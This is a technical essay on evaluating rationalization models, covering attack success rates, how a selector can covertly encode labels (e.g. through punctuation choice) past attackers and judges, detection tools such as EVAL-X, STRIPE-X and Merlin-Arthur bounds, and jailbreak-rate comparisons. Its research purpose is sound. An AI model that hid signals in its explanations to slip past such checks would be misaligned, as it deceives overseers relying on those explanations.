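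This third cause matters because a model with a high success rate can have fairly good rationales. At 20% sparsity on beer appearance, 69.8% of the words RNP selects are in the annotated passages. Those passages could still contain a code, for instance in the punctuation. But the success rate measures how the predictor responds to the attacker's words, and the generator may rarely select similar words.

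### Reading the attack rationales

The most direct way to find the cause is to have people read a random sample of successful attack rationales, mixed with random selections and the generator's own rationales so that they can't assume every item is an attack. Readers should first see only the selected words and judge whether they sound positive, negative or neither, and which aspect they concern. They should then see the full review, to catch phrases that the attacker has taken out of context.

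Suppose the attack succeeds on 180 of 200 reviews, half of them positive, and the readers sort the successes like this:

| What the selected words contain | Positive reviews labelled "negative" | Negative reviews labelled "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the wrong label, right aspect | 15 | 10 |
| Evidence for the wrong label, other aspect | 20 | 15 |
| No evidence for the wrong label | 60 | 60 |

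Real evidence accounts for 60 of the 180 successes. A default answer of "negative" to uninformative words could explain the 60 successes on positive reviews in the last row, but not the 60 on negative reviews, where the predictor answered "positive" to equally uninformative words. These different answers suggest a code or accidental errors.

To distinguish a code from accidental errors, one can check whether the generator uses the words as a signal. For each word, this means comparing the percentage of positive reviews among those where the generator selected it with the percentage among all reviews that contain it. In the punctuation example, the figures for the full stop are 90% and 50%. For a phrase of praise, they might be 97% and 95%, since the phrase indicates a positive review whether or not the generator selects it. The comparison may not be meaningful for "pepper", because the generator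 hardly ever selects it.

A word can have a large gap for a good reason, without being part of a code. For example, the generator may select "head" as part of "creamy head" in positive reviews and skip it elsewhere. Giving the predictor each word alone helps distinguish the two cases. If "head" alone gets a probability near 0.5 and a full stop alone gets 0.9, the full stop is more likely to be part of a code.

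### Passing them to a full-text predictor

Reading the selections is slow and readers disagree, but a full-text predictor for the same aspect can classify many more of them. If it also predicts the attacker's target label, the selected words probably contain real evidence for that label. If it predicts the true label or gives no clear prediction, while the model's own predictor confidently predicts the target, a code or an accidental error is more likely.

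The result needs a baseline, because the full-text predictor gives a label even when the words are uninformative. In the random-selection experiment on beer aroma, it was wrong about 42% of the time. Two models could both have an ASR of 90% on the same kind of data. If the full-text predictor gives the target label for 45% of the attack rationales against the first model, those rationales contain hardly more opposing evidence than random words. If it gives the target label for 80% of the attack rationales against the second, most of that model's errors have some basis in the text.

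Liu and colleagues applied this check to random selections but report no such result for attack rationales. That result would have been useful, and they had already trained the full-text predictor. However, this predictor still makes errors on short fragments, so a judge trained on random subsets, such as EVAL-X, is preferable.

The full-text predictor and human readers can also disagree because aspect ratings are correlated. A predictor for appearance may have learned that complaints about taste indicate a bad-looking beer, while a reader would reject those complaints as irrelevant. The correlation is a fault, but it comes from the reviews, not the generator.

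Another option is to let the attacker select only punctuation and a short list of words such as "the" and "of", leaving out words such as "not" and "but" that affect sentiment. Such an attacker has almost no access to real opposing evidence. If it still succeeds on most reviews of both classes, mixed reviews do not explain its success.

The same restricted attacker should also be run against a predictor trained without a generator, such as one trained on new random selections in every epoch. This predictor can't share a code with a generator, so the attacker's successes against it come from defaults, accidental errors or correlations in the data. If the restricted attack succeeds on 88% of reviews against RNP and 56% against this control, most of the difference probably comes from training with the generator.

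### A rate near 50%

A success rate near 50% shows that this attacker failed to steer the predictor towards the wrong labels overall. The predictor may still be insensitive to content or rely on a code. On balanced data, all of these cases have the same average:

| Case | ASR on positive reviews | ASR on negative reviews | Probability of the predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor always answers "negative" | 100% | 0% | Any value above 0.5 |
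| Predictor usually answers "negative" to the attacker's words | 90% | 10% | Any value above 0.5 |
| Predictor is undecided about the attacker's words | 50% | 50% | Just above 0.5 |
| Predictor uses a punctuation code, but the attacker selects marks at random | 50% | 50% | 0.9 |

The class-wise rates identify the first two cases. The last two differ only in the predictor's confidence. In the last case, the predictor is as vulnerable as it could be, but the attacker hasn't learned which reviews are positive. The attack success rate would start near 50% and rise as the attacker learned to classify them, so a rate taken from an early epoch could make a badly degenerate model look sound.

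A near-chance attack success rate is also harder to interpret for A2I, because neutral-answer training aims to produce it. A rate near 50% for the attacker used in training shows that the training met its target, much as a low training error shows that a model fits its training data.

A drop to 50% is still some evidence against a persistent code. In the punctuation example, the attacker can succeed every time even after neutral-answer training, as long as the generator keeps using the code. A drop therefore means that either the generator has largely stopped using the code or the attacker has stopped finding it.

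The attacker could stop finding a code that still works because the predictor changes while the attacker trains. Suppose the model uses both full stops and the word "the" as signs of a positive review. The attacker finds full stops first, and the predictor learns to treat them as neutral. If the attacker has by then become almost certain to select only full stops, it rarely tries "the" and gets little gradient towards it. The success rate then settles near 50%, even though the model still uses "the" as a sign of a positive review.

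The rate also bears on mixed reviews. By Liu and colleagues' derivation, the predictor in A2I still treats real praise as positive, so an attack that uses such praise should succeed. If a share m of reviews contains usable evidence for the wrong label and the attacker gets a coin toss on the rest, its success rate is

m + (1 − m)/2.

The rate would be 60% if m were 20%, and 68% if m were 36%. A rate near 50% implies that m is close to zero for this attacker, which is hard to reconcile with reviews that call a good-looking beer "murky". Perhaps most opposing evidence concerns other aspects, and the predictor has learned to ignore it. Perhaps the predictor also gives neutral predictions on some evidence it should use. Its accuracy on the generator's rationales rises slightly with A2I in all three 20% settings, so any such loss can't be large, at least for the words the generator selects.

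### Rates well below 50%

Liu and colleagues treat a low success rate as a sign of robustness, which would make 10% better than 50%. Yet A2I is designed to produce a rate of 50%. Their toy example has the same tension. They first suppose that the predictor relies on a genuine positive phrase found only in positive reviews. The attacker can't find such a phrase in a negative review, so it struggles to change the label, which suggests a rate near 0%. In the next paragraph, they say that a reasonable predictor should treat the attacker's words as noise and answer at random, which gives 50%.

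The first half of the example covers only attacks on negative reviews. In a positive review, the attacker may not find a complaint, but it can select "the", which a two-class predictor must label either positive or negative. If the predictor labels it negative, the attack succeeds. If the predictor labels it positive, the attacker can use "the" to attack negative reviews instead.

Suppose every review contains a neutral selection that looks much the same to the predictor in all of them. An attacker that always makes this selection gets the same prediction every time, which is wrong for one of the two classes. On balanced data, this attack succeeds 50% of the time without training or labels, so the best possible attack must succeed at least that often.

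A trained attacker can score well below 50% against a content-dependent predictor when it can't avoid selecting evidence for the true label. This is more likely in short texts or when the attacker has to select a large share of the words. If only 30% of reviews contain enough neutral words to fill the selection, every possible selection from the other reviews includes at least faint evidence for the true label, which the predictor uses. If the predictor predicts "negative" from neutral words, the attack succeeds on 30% of positive reviews and no negative ones, an average of 15%.

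Neutral-answer training would probably raise the content-dependent model's success rate from 15% towards 50%, because the predictor would learn to give an even split for the faint evidence that the attacker selects. The same training can lower the success rate of a model with a code from near 100% to near 50%. The second half of the toy example therefore describes the training target, while the first half describes a predictor that has never had this training.

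In the beer reviews, an attacker at 10% sparsity has to select only 14 or 15 words, and most reviews should contain that many neutral ones, counting punctuation marks. An attack success rate of 15% would therefore suggest that the attacker had failed to train, or that it was selecting much the same words as the generator. Running the fixed neutral selection, which always picks commas and "the", would reveal a training failure, since a trained attacker should succeed at least as often. Comparing the attacker's selection with the generator's would reveal any overlap.

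If the fixed neutral selection also scores well below 50%, the words are not neutral. Unhappy reviewers might use more commas, for example, and the predictor could have learned this from the data.

### Retesting with new attackers

Over the years, many defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail, have resisted the attacks in their own papers and later failed against others. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for each defense. The researchers who proposed the defenses had also tried adaptive attacks, but had not taken them far enough. More recently, people have begun to automate this work. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, a page on Carlini's website,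 collects logs of attempts by language models such as o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to break such defenses.

A2I has the same weakness as those evaluations, because the attacker that reports 50% is the one the predictor learned to resist. A better test would go as follows:

1. Freeze the generator and predictor at the epoch whose accuracy and rationale F1 the authors report.
2. Check the attacker on a planted code. Use the true labels to select full stops from positive reviews and commas from negative ones, train a separate predictor on these selections, and attack it.
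3. Train new attackers on the frozen model from several random seeds, with at least two architectures and several sparsity levels, until longer training no longer helps.
4. Add at least one attack that doesn't use gradients.
5. Choose the strongest attacker on one set of reviews and report its class-wise rates on another.

The planted code tests whether the attacker can find a code. If the attacker succeeds on 95% of reviews with the planted code and 50% against A2I, the 50% is much stronger evidence about A2I than it would be alone. If it also gets 50% with the planted code, the test provides no evidence about A2I. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* uses a similar idea for image classifiers, altering them so that a successful attack must exist. A code that requires two marks together would be a harder control than a single full stop.

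The fourth step is needed because A2I may make gradients less useful. If the predictor gives nearly 0.5 to most selections, small changes to the mask barely affect its output, so gradients offer the attacker little guidance even when a very different selection would work. A simple alternative, which needs true labels but no training, is to copy the generator, as the attacker does in the toy example. This attack ranks words by the gap between the two shares of positive reviews described earlier. It then selects the words that the generator's choices have made look most positive from each negative review, and those made to look most negative from each positive review.

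Evaluators can also adapt an attack to A2I's training history. If the original attacker mostly selected full stops, evaluators could bar a new attacker from selecting full stops. Any success would then come from words on which the predictor had less training to stay neutral.

If an attack on a model trained at 10% sparsity succeeds only at 30%, the unfamiliar rationale length is a likely cause of its success, so evaluations should report the strongest result at 10% separately.

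The best of many attackers can score above its true success rate by luck. If 30 attackers each had a true success rate of 50% and got independent results on 200 reviews, the best would score about 57% on average. Choosing the attacker on half of the development set and measuring its success rate on the other half removes this bias.

Liu and colleagues report no retest of this kind, so their curves don't show whether A2I resists attackers in general or only the one it trained with. The following table assumes balanced data, or class-wise rates averaged with equal weight.

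| Result | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High in both classes | Trivial patterns, real opposing evidence, or errors on unfamiliar words | Read a sample of attack rationales, pass them to a full-text predictor, and limit an attacker to neutral words |
| High in one class and low in the other | A default answer to uninformative words, or opposing evidence that is common in only one class | Give the predictor neutral words from both classes and compare its answers |
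| Near 50% in both classes, with probabilities near 0.5 | Neutral-answer training that works, at least against this attacker | Freeze the model and train new attackers |
| Near 50% in both classes, with confident predictions | A weak attacker, or a predictor whose answers vary haphazardly | Test the attacker on a planted code, train it for longer, and give it the true label |
| Well below 50% in both classes | Evidence for the true label that the attacker can't avoid, or an attacker that failed to train or copied the generator | Run a fixed neutral selection and compare the attacker's words with the generator's |
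| Near 50% for the original attacker but high for a new one | A predictor that learned to resist only the original attacker's selections | Read the new attack rationales to see whether they contain a code or real evidence |

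## Checking the conclusion with independent predictors and formal bounds

Even a well-trained attacker can miss a code. A more direct check is to give the generator's rationales to a classifier that never trained with the generator. This classifier had no chance to learn the code, so its accuracy depends on how well the selected words themselves predict the label.

### A judge trained on random selections

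A selector can encode the label in its choice of positions while selecting very few of them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves this for models that train a selector and a predictor together. If the input fully determines the label, has at least as many positions as there are classes, and training penalizes every selected position, then the model's best solution selects at most one position. The selector classifies the input itself and uses a different position to stand for each class.

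A similar result holds for uncertain labels. Several positions can be selected in a huge number of combinations, each of which can stand for a different probability. The predictor could then give well-calibrated probabilities without using any of the words. RNP's penalty pulls rationales towards a target length, which may be more than one word, but longer rationales only give a code more combinations to use.

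To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train EVAL-X, a classifier that receives random parts of the input. A coin toss decides whether to keep each position. Training maximizes

E[log q(Y | R ⊙ X)],

where R is the random mask and q is the probability that EVAL-X gives to the true label. The mask has no connection with the label, so EVAL-X can learn only from the values it receives. At its optimum it gives P(Y|Z), whereas a predictor trained with the generator gives P(Y|Z, g). On the punctuation code, RNP's predictor is right for 90% of reviews and EVAL-X would be right for about 50%.

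The other predictors that could be used for this check are weaker choices. A new predictor trained on the generator's selections would learn the same code, and a predictor trained on full text has not been trained on fragments.

The clearest experiment uses MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Jethani and colleagues trained four selection methods and set each to select as few pixels as possible while staying within 5% of the accuracy of a model that used the whole image. They then gave the selected pixels to EVAL-X:

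| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected a single pixel. Its own predictor identified the digit from that pixel almost every time, while EVAL-X did little better than guessing among ten digits. REAL-X, the proposed remedy, trains its predictor on random selections, so the predictor cannot learn a code from the generator. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimization but trains the generator and predictor together.

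REAL-X has an advantage in this table because its predictor and the judge are trained the same way. A separate test with two radiologists is more convincing. They ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08 and L2X's was 3.57, where 1 is best.

Applying the method to reviews takes some care, because a coin toss for each word keeps about 72 words of a 144-word review and almost never as few as 14. A typical rationale would differ from the training inputs of such an EVAL-X nearly as much as it differs from those of a full-text predictor. Varying the share of words kept during training, down to 10% or less, should help. REAL-X itself may be harder to apply to reviews, since a similar attempt by Liu, Deng and colleagues on beer reviews failed.

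The judge also needs a control, because low accuracy could mean that it is bad at reading short fragments. Human-annotated passages, cut to the same length as the rationales, can provide one. Suppose RNP's own predictor is right on 86% of RNP's rationales and the judge on 60%. If the judge reaches 85% on the annotated passages, a code is a likely explanation for the gap. If it reaches only 62%, the judge is too weak to show whether a code explains the gap.

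### A formal definition of encoding

EVAL-X compares two accuracies, but it doesn't define what a code is. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply a definition. Let v be a set of positions and a the words found there. Let E_v be 1 if the generator selects exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. A selection method encodes if, for selections that it makes with some positive probability, Y and E_v are dependent given the words. In that case,

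P(Y | X_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(Y | X_v = a).

The right-hand side is the probability of the label given that the text has these words in these positions. The left-hand side also conditions on the generator having chosen them. For the full stop in the punctuation example, the left-hand side is 0.9 and the right-hand side is 0.5. One way to find codes among attack rationales is to apply this definition to one word at a time, comparing how often the word is positive when selected with how often it is positive overall.

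The definition also covers cases where the selected values are real evidence. Suppose a, b and c are fair coin tosses. The label equals a with probability 0.9 when c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 when c is 0. The generator selects a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. A predictor that repeats the selected value is right 90% of the time. But the value of a on its own matches the label only 70% of the time, because the label depends on a only when c is 1. The other 20 points come from the generator's choice of a, which reveals c.

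This selection also passes a comprehensiveness test, because the unselected b and c give no information about the label when c is 1. The test detects the punctuation code but not this one.

Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. However, a limit on length can put that best score out of reach, and then EVAL-X may prefer a selection that encodes to one that doesn't. They therefore subtract a penalty:

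STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − w · I(E_v; Y | X_v).

The EVAL-X score is the average log-probability that the judge gives to the true label. The second term is the mutual information between the label and the generator's choice, given the selected values, and w is a weight, which they set to 20. For the three coins, the scores work out as follows:

| Selection | EVAL-X | Information in the choice | STRIPE-X |
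|---|---|---|---|
| c, plus whichever of a and b matters | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| a if c is 1, b if c is 0 | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |

If only one coin may be selected, EVAL-X scores the selection in the last row highest, while STRIPE-X scores it lowest. A method that doesn't encode can't score below −H(Y), which is −0.69 for two balanced classes, so a lower score is a sign of encoding.

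Puli and colleagues used this threshold to test explanations written by the language model Llama 3. They wrote short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "that is it" or by "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The model had to predict the sentiment about the film and select all the words it had relied on. Its selections scored −2.78. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined whether the adjectives were swapped.

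Random-subset training did not prevent this kind of omission. REAL-X made a selection equivalent to the last row's on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation and on every input in a task with pictures of cats and dogs.

Encoding is a broader fault than a lack of content dependence. If the rationale is "hollow" and the predictor answers "negative", the answer follows from the word's meaning. The selection still encodes, because the reader can't tell that the word applies to the film. An attack could also succeed by selecting "resplendent" from the same review to reverse the prediction, even though neither word is a trivial pattern. In beer reviews, a generator that selects "great" when it refers to the color but skips it when it refers to the taste would also encode to some extent. A score below the threshold therefore shows that the rationale leaves out context that affected the selection,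 but someone has to read the selected words to find out whether they are meaningless.

The penalty is also hard to estimate for ordinary rationales. Puli and colleagues worked with one input out of five, one image patch out of four, or the five selections that Llama 3 made most often. A generator that selects 14 words out of 145 may never make the same selection twice, so there is almost no data for estimating E_v. For reviews, the practical options are to test common words one at a time or to group similar selections.

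### What overlap with human annotations adds and misses

Rationale F1 can catch a fault that both of these scores miss. The aspect ratings are correlated, so a judge trained on appearance labels will give credit for a rationale that selects a complaint about taste. Selecting that complaint lowers F1, because the annotators marked only passages about appearance.

But F1 can fall sharply when the generator selects evidence that the annotators didn't mark. In a hotel review, for example, the annotators might mark 20 words about a friendly receptionist, while the generator selects ten words, four from that passage and six from a remark that the porter carried the bags up without being asked. Precision is 40%, recall is 20% and F1 is 26.7, even though all ten words are about service. If the annotators then agreed that the six words count, precision would rise to 100%, recall to about 38% and F1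 to 55.6, without any change to the model. Showing annotators the words that only the generator selected would therefore be a useful check before treating a low F1 as a sign of bad rationales.

Puli and colleagues also point out that human evaluation works only where people know precisely which inputs matter, which is a fair assumption for hotel service but less so for a medical scan.

On hotel service, RNP reaches 97.5% accuracy, but its rationales have an F1 of only 33.5 against human annotations. An independent judge such as EVAL-X can often determine what F1 can't, which is whether RNP relies on evidence the annotators didn't mark or on a code that signals the label through the choice of words. If EVAL-X reached 95% accuracy on the same rationales, unmarked evidence would be a much better explanation than a code. If it reached 60% on them but did well on annotated passages, a code would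 be the much better explanation.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

These checks depend on a trained judge, which can be wrong. Wäldchen and colleagues, whose fruit and fish example showed how a code can escape most attacks, instead try to prove that the selected features are informative. Their method borrows its names from a protocol in complexity theory. Merlin corresponds to the generator and selects features that support the true class. Morgana corresponds to the attacker and selects features that support the wrong class. Arthur corresponds to the predictor and classifies the selection without knowing who made it. Unlike the predictor, Arthur may also answer "don't know".

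Two error rates on test data describe the outcome:

- **Completeness** is Arthur's accuracy on Merlin's selections, taken for the class where it is lower. It is at least 1 − ε_c.
- **Soundness** concerns Morgana's success rate, taken for the class where it is higher. That rate is at most ε_s, and a "don't know" counts as a failed attack.

So ε_s is an ordinary class-wise ASR for the more vulnerable class. The aim is to use these two rates to assess the precision of Merlin's features. For a randomly drawn text, consider all texts that contain the features Merlin selects from it, even if Merlin would select other features from those texts. Precision is the average share of them that have the same label as the drawn text. A full stop used as a code has a precision of 0.5 on balanced data, because it occurs in every review of both classes.

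The theorem says that

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B),

where B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. For a precision above 0.5, the average mutual information between the features and the label is then at least

H(Y) − H_b(precision),

where H_b(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p.

If Merlin convinces Arthur with a feature that is also common in the other class, Morgana can select that feature from texts in the other class and fool Arthur. So if Morgana rarely succeeds, the features Merlin uses to convince Arthur must be rare in the other class. The theorem's quantities κ and α account for two ways this argument can fail.

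The first, κ, is the asymmetric feature correlation. It is large when a group of features is spread over many texts in one class but concentrated in a few texts in the other. In the fruit-and-fish data, κ is 6, completeness is 6/7 and Morgana's success rate is 1/7, but the true precision is only 0.5. The formula correctly gives a lower bound of 0.36 on precision, which is too low to be useful. Setting κ to 1 would raise the bound to 0.71, which is false. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which extends the method to encoded concepts, also warns that features can be uninformative when κ is large.

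The second, α, is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's. It covers only texts of the wrong class that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully. Morgana's success rate on these texts is divided by Merlin's success rate on the corresponding texts of the right class. If Merlin always convinces Arthur with full stops, and Morgana convinces him on half of the opposing reviews that contain one, α is 0.5. Morgana only has to use the features Merlin has found, not find every possible attack.

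Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and α stay within moderate limits. They say they can't currently confirm that a dataset has a small κ, but conjecture that a large one would be computationally hard for Merlin to exploit. For α, they argue that Morgana should use an algorithm at least as powerful as Merlin's. A planted code, like those used to test a new attacker, gives a rough estimate of α for that code.

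### Working the bound

With balanced classes, the formula gives these values:

| Completeness | Attack success in the worse class | κ/α | Precision is at least | Information is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 0.72 | 0.14 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 6 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 90% | 1% | 6 | 0.84 | 0.36 bits |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 0.54 | under 0.01 bits |

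The information falls much faster than one might expect from the two rates. An attacker half as successful as Merlin (α = 0.5) has the same effect on the bound as a κ of 2.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the largest number of features that any one input contains. This limit is too loose to be much use for reviews. If a feature is an unbroken phrase of 14 words, a 145-word review contains 132 of them. Guaranteeing 0.28 bits at 90% completeness would then require an attack success rate below 0.08%, or about one review in 1,300. If the 14 words may come from anywhere in the review, the limit is far weaker. The real κ is probably far smaller than the limit, but nobody has measured it for such data.

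Long rationales also make the result hard to check. Precision can be estimated only if several texts contain the same feature, and a particular set of 14 words may occur in only one review. In the MNIST experiments, one selection of pixels from a "4" occurred in only 13 other images, all of which showed a 4.

On two pairs of digits (2 and 4, and 6 and 9), the calculated bound stayed below the measured precision, as it should if κ and α are moderate. The bound was close to the measured precision for large selections but fell sharply for very small ones. One reason was that Arthur tended to do poorly on one class while doing well on the other. Completeness counts only the worse class, so this lowered it more than it would lower overall accuracy.

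Another experiment tested whether a model could use a code to conceal discrimination. Wäldchen and colleagues took census data, removed two attributes closely tied to sex, and trained the classifier to accept only men. Merlin could reveal one attribute per person, with a penalty for revealing "sex". Without Morgana's term in Arthur's loss, Merlin selected "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, so Arthur could infer a person's sex from the choice of attribute.

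When training included Morgana's term and a moderate penalty, Merlin went back to revealing "sex". With a heavier penalty, Merlin hid it again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the classifier no longer discriminated effectively. The code worked only when training did not penalize unsound answers. The experiment also favored the attacker, with few attributes and one selection at a time.

### Abstention compared with a 50% answer

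An A2I predictor still has to choose a label for neutral words, so the best possible attack on balanced data succeeds at least half the time if every review contains such words. At a 50% attack success rate, the bound guarantees almost nothing, even with 90% completeness and the most favorable κ and α, as the last row of the table shows. The same would be true of a predictor that relies entirely on content, so this result is weak evidence about the quality of A2I's rationales.

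Abstention removes the difficulty because Arthur can answer "don't know" when given the word "the", whichever class the review belongs to. The ideal attack success rate is therefore close to zero. But a predictor that always abstains also has a rate of zero and is useless, so completeness has to be reported alongside the attack success rate.

The training losses differ too. On Morgana's selections, Arthur's loss is

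−ln(probability of "don't know" + probability of the true class).

If the generator's and the attacker's full stops in the punctuation example have equal weight, "negative" is a better answer than "don't know", because it is right for all the attacker's full stops and also for ten of the generator's 100. The Merlin-Arthur loss is then lowest at 0.45 for "positive" and 0.55 for "negative", so the code fails at once, at least until the attacker switches marks. A2I's neutral target would leave "positive" at 0.7. Wäldchen and colleagues give Morgana's term more than half the weight, which lowers "positive" further. In their illustration, Arthur eventually abstains on features that both sides can use, and Merlin switches to unambiguous ones.

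An A2I predictor could also abstain without new training, for example by treating any probability between 0.2 and 0.8 as "don't know". The attacker's full stops, which get 0.7, would then fail, but so would the generator's, and completeness would fall to zero. A code can't pass both tests at the same threshold, because Arthur receives the same full stop from either source. Real praise, which has a probability of 0.875 in the earlier derivation, would still count as positive, although the attacker could use it on the 30% of negative reviews that contain it. Reporting completeness and attack success at several thresholds would make A2I comparable with Merlin-Arthur classifiers. The final threshold should be chosen using separate data.

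Reporting an ASR on its own avoids the assumptions about κ and α only because it involves no formal claim about the features. Anyone who infers from a low ASR that the rationales are informative needs similar assumptions, as the fruit-and-fish data show.

The theorem covers only two classes and assumes that each input has one definite label, which is a poor fit for beer ratings close to the line between "positive" and "negative". High mutual information also doesn't rule out a misleading correlation in the data. When the census data kept marital status, which is an informative feature, Merlin could use it to communicate sex.

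### Extensions to language models

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) is the main extension to text, applying the method to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Arthur is the language model. Merlin and Morgana use an explanation method, AtMan, instead of trained networks. AtMan hides one word or sentence at a time and measures how the model's answer probabilities change. Merlin then hides the 60% of the document whose removal leaves the correct answer most likely, while Morgana hides the 60% whose removal makes a wrong answer most likely.

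The researchers then train Arthur on the original document and both altered versions. For Morgana's version, the training targets are the correct answer and a refusal, with equal weight. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several places, the results were:

| Model | Standard training: completeness / soundness | Merlin-Arthur training: completeness / soundness | Information score after Merlin-Arthur training |
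|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 98% / 26% | 90% / 90% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 99% / 28% | 94% / 92% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 99% / 24% | 93% / 92% | 0.37 |

Soundness here is the share of Morgana's documents on which the model avoids a wrong answer. The information score after standard training was 0 for all three models. Accuracy on the original documents was about the same after either kind of training, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the difference. The gains were less consistent elsewhere, and on TriviaQA, Qwen's soundness was lower after Merlin-Arthur training (85%) than after standard training (92%).

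The score is supposed to be a guaranteed minimum of information, but Deiseroth and colleagues use a simplified formula without κ or α, which in effect sets both to 1. For the smallest Llama model, a κ of 2 would halve the guarantee. The published scores also don't always follow from the published rates. Before training, the same model had a completeness of 98% and a soundness of 89% on the SQuAD 2.0 questions. The formula gives about 0.47 for these rates, but the paper reports 0.

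The definitions create a more serious problem. To separate bad explanations from bad predictions, the paper measures both rates only on questions that the model answers correctly from the original document. It also counts a correct answer to Morgana's version as sound. A model that ignores the document and answers from memory will get the same questions right with Merlin's version and with Morgana's. Both rates will then be 100%, and the formula will give one full bit of information even though the model never used the document.

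Parcalabescu, in an online article also called *Bounding Hallucinations*, describes a stricter version in which the model must refuse to answer when given Morgana's documents. The model that answers from memory then has a soundness of 0% and a score of 0. Under this definition, across five sets of questions, Merlin-Arthur training reduced wrong answers under insufficient context by 18 to 20 percentage points compared with standard training, and raised the score by up to 0.38. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

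The selections in both versions are approximate, since a document of 40 sentences has more than a trillion possible selections. Parcalabescu reports that AtMan's choices agree closely with an exhaustive search and argues that any approximation only makes the guarantee more cautious. This is right for Merlin, because worse supporting evidence lowers completeness, but approximating Morgana makes the guarantee less cautious. If a stronger adversary could fool the smallest Llama model on 20% of the HotpotQA questions instead of 10%, the guaranteed information would fall from 0.28 bits to 0.14.

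## Comparing the rate with those of attacks that change the text or training data

Wäldchen and colleagues could relate an attack success rate to the information in the selected words because their attacker, like Liu and colleagues', selects from the original text. Other attacks on rationalization models insert sentences, replace words or tamper with the training data. Papers often report an attack success rate for these attacks too, but most of these rates measure how well the generator, or a classifier that reads the full text, performs on altered input.

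### When two rates estimate the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds on a case drawn from some wider population. Comparing two rates then requires "conceptual coherence", meaning that the two probabilities are worth comparing, and "measurement validity", meaning that each rate measures its probability accurately. A larger sample doesn't make up for a lack of coherence, just as it wouldn't fix a comparison of a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate.

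Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study of two ways to jailbreak a Llama 2 model, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older one, GCG. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while GCG drew one. If each response has a 1% chance of succeeding, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

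*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) notes that rates also vary with the attack's budget and the model's configuration. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* objects that Chouldechova and colleagues' diagnosis is qualitative and doesn't give the size of the resulting error. For rationalization models, the published figures often allow a rough calculation of that error.

### Inserted sentences

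In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether a generator could protect the predictor by leaving out text that an attacker had added. They inserted a sentence at the start or end of each test input, without retraining the model. Random words and unrelated Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only one or two points. A stronger attack used a sentence expressing the opposite sentiment about something irrelevant, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review. The correct label stays the same, so the attack succeeds when a correct prediction becomes wrong.

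Chen and colleagues reported drops in accuracy. Dividing each drop by the original accuracy gives the lowest possible success rate among inputs that the model first classified correctly. (The real rate is higher if the sentence also corrected some errors.) VIB and SPECTRA are rationalization models with a limit on how much the generator selects, and the baseline is a BERT classifier that reads the full text:

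| Model | Beer appearance: accuracy before and after | Lowest possible success rate | Hotel cleanliness: accuracy before and after | Lowest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text BERT | 93.8% → 59.5% | 37% | 99.5% → 79.3% | 20% |
| VIB | 93.8% → 88.0% | 6% | 94.0% → 59.3% | 37% |
| SPECTRA | 95.4% → 89.7% | 6% | 94.5% → 51.3% | 46% |

On the beer reviews, the full-text classifier's accuracy fell below 68.9%, the score for always predicting the larger class, while the rationalization models lost less than six points. On the hotel reviews, the rationalization models did worse than the full-text classifier.

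The choice of words seems to explain much of this reversal. When the sentence added to a hotel review called a car "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" or "new". When the sentence added to a beer review called tea "horrible" or "fabulous", VIB selected the adjective only 20.5% of the time.

If an attack inserts a sentence about a dirty car into a hotel review and the generator wrongly selects "dirty", a predictor that classifies the hotel as not clean is still using the meaning of the word it received. Inserted sentences can therefore have a high success rate even when the predictor's output depends entirely on the content of the selected text.

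A model that uses a code can also have a low rate. In the punctuation example, if the inserted sentence changes how the generator classifies the review, the generator selects a different mark, which changes the prediction. Otherwise, the code works as before. The result therefore depends on how well the generator classifies the altered review.

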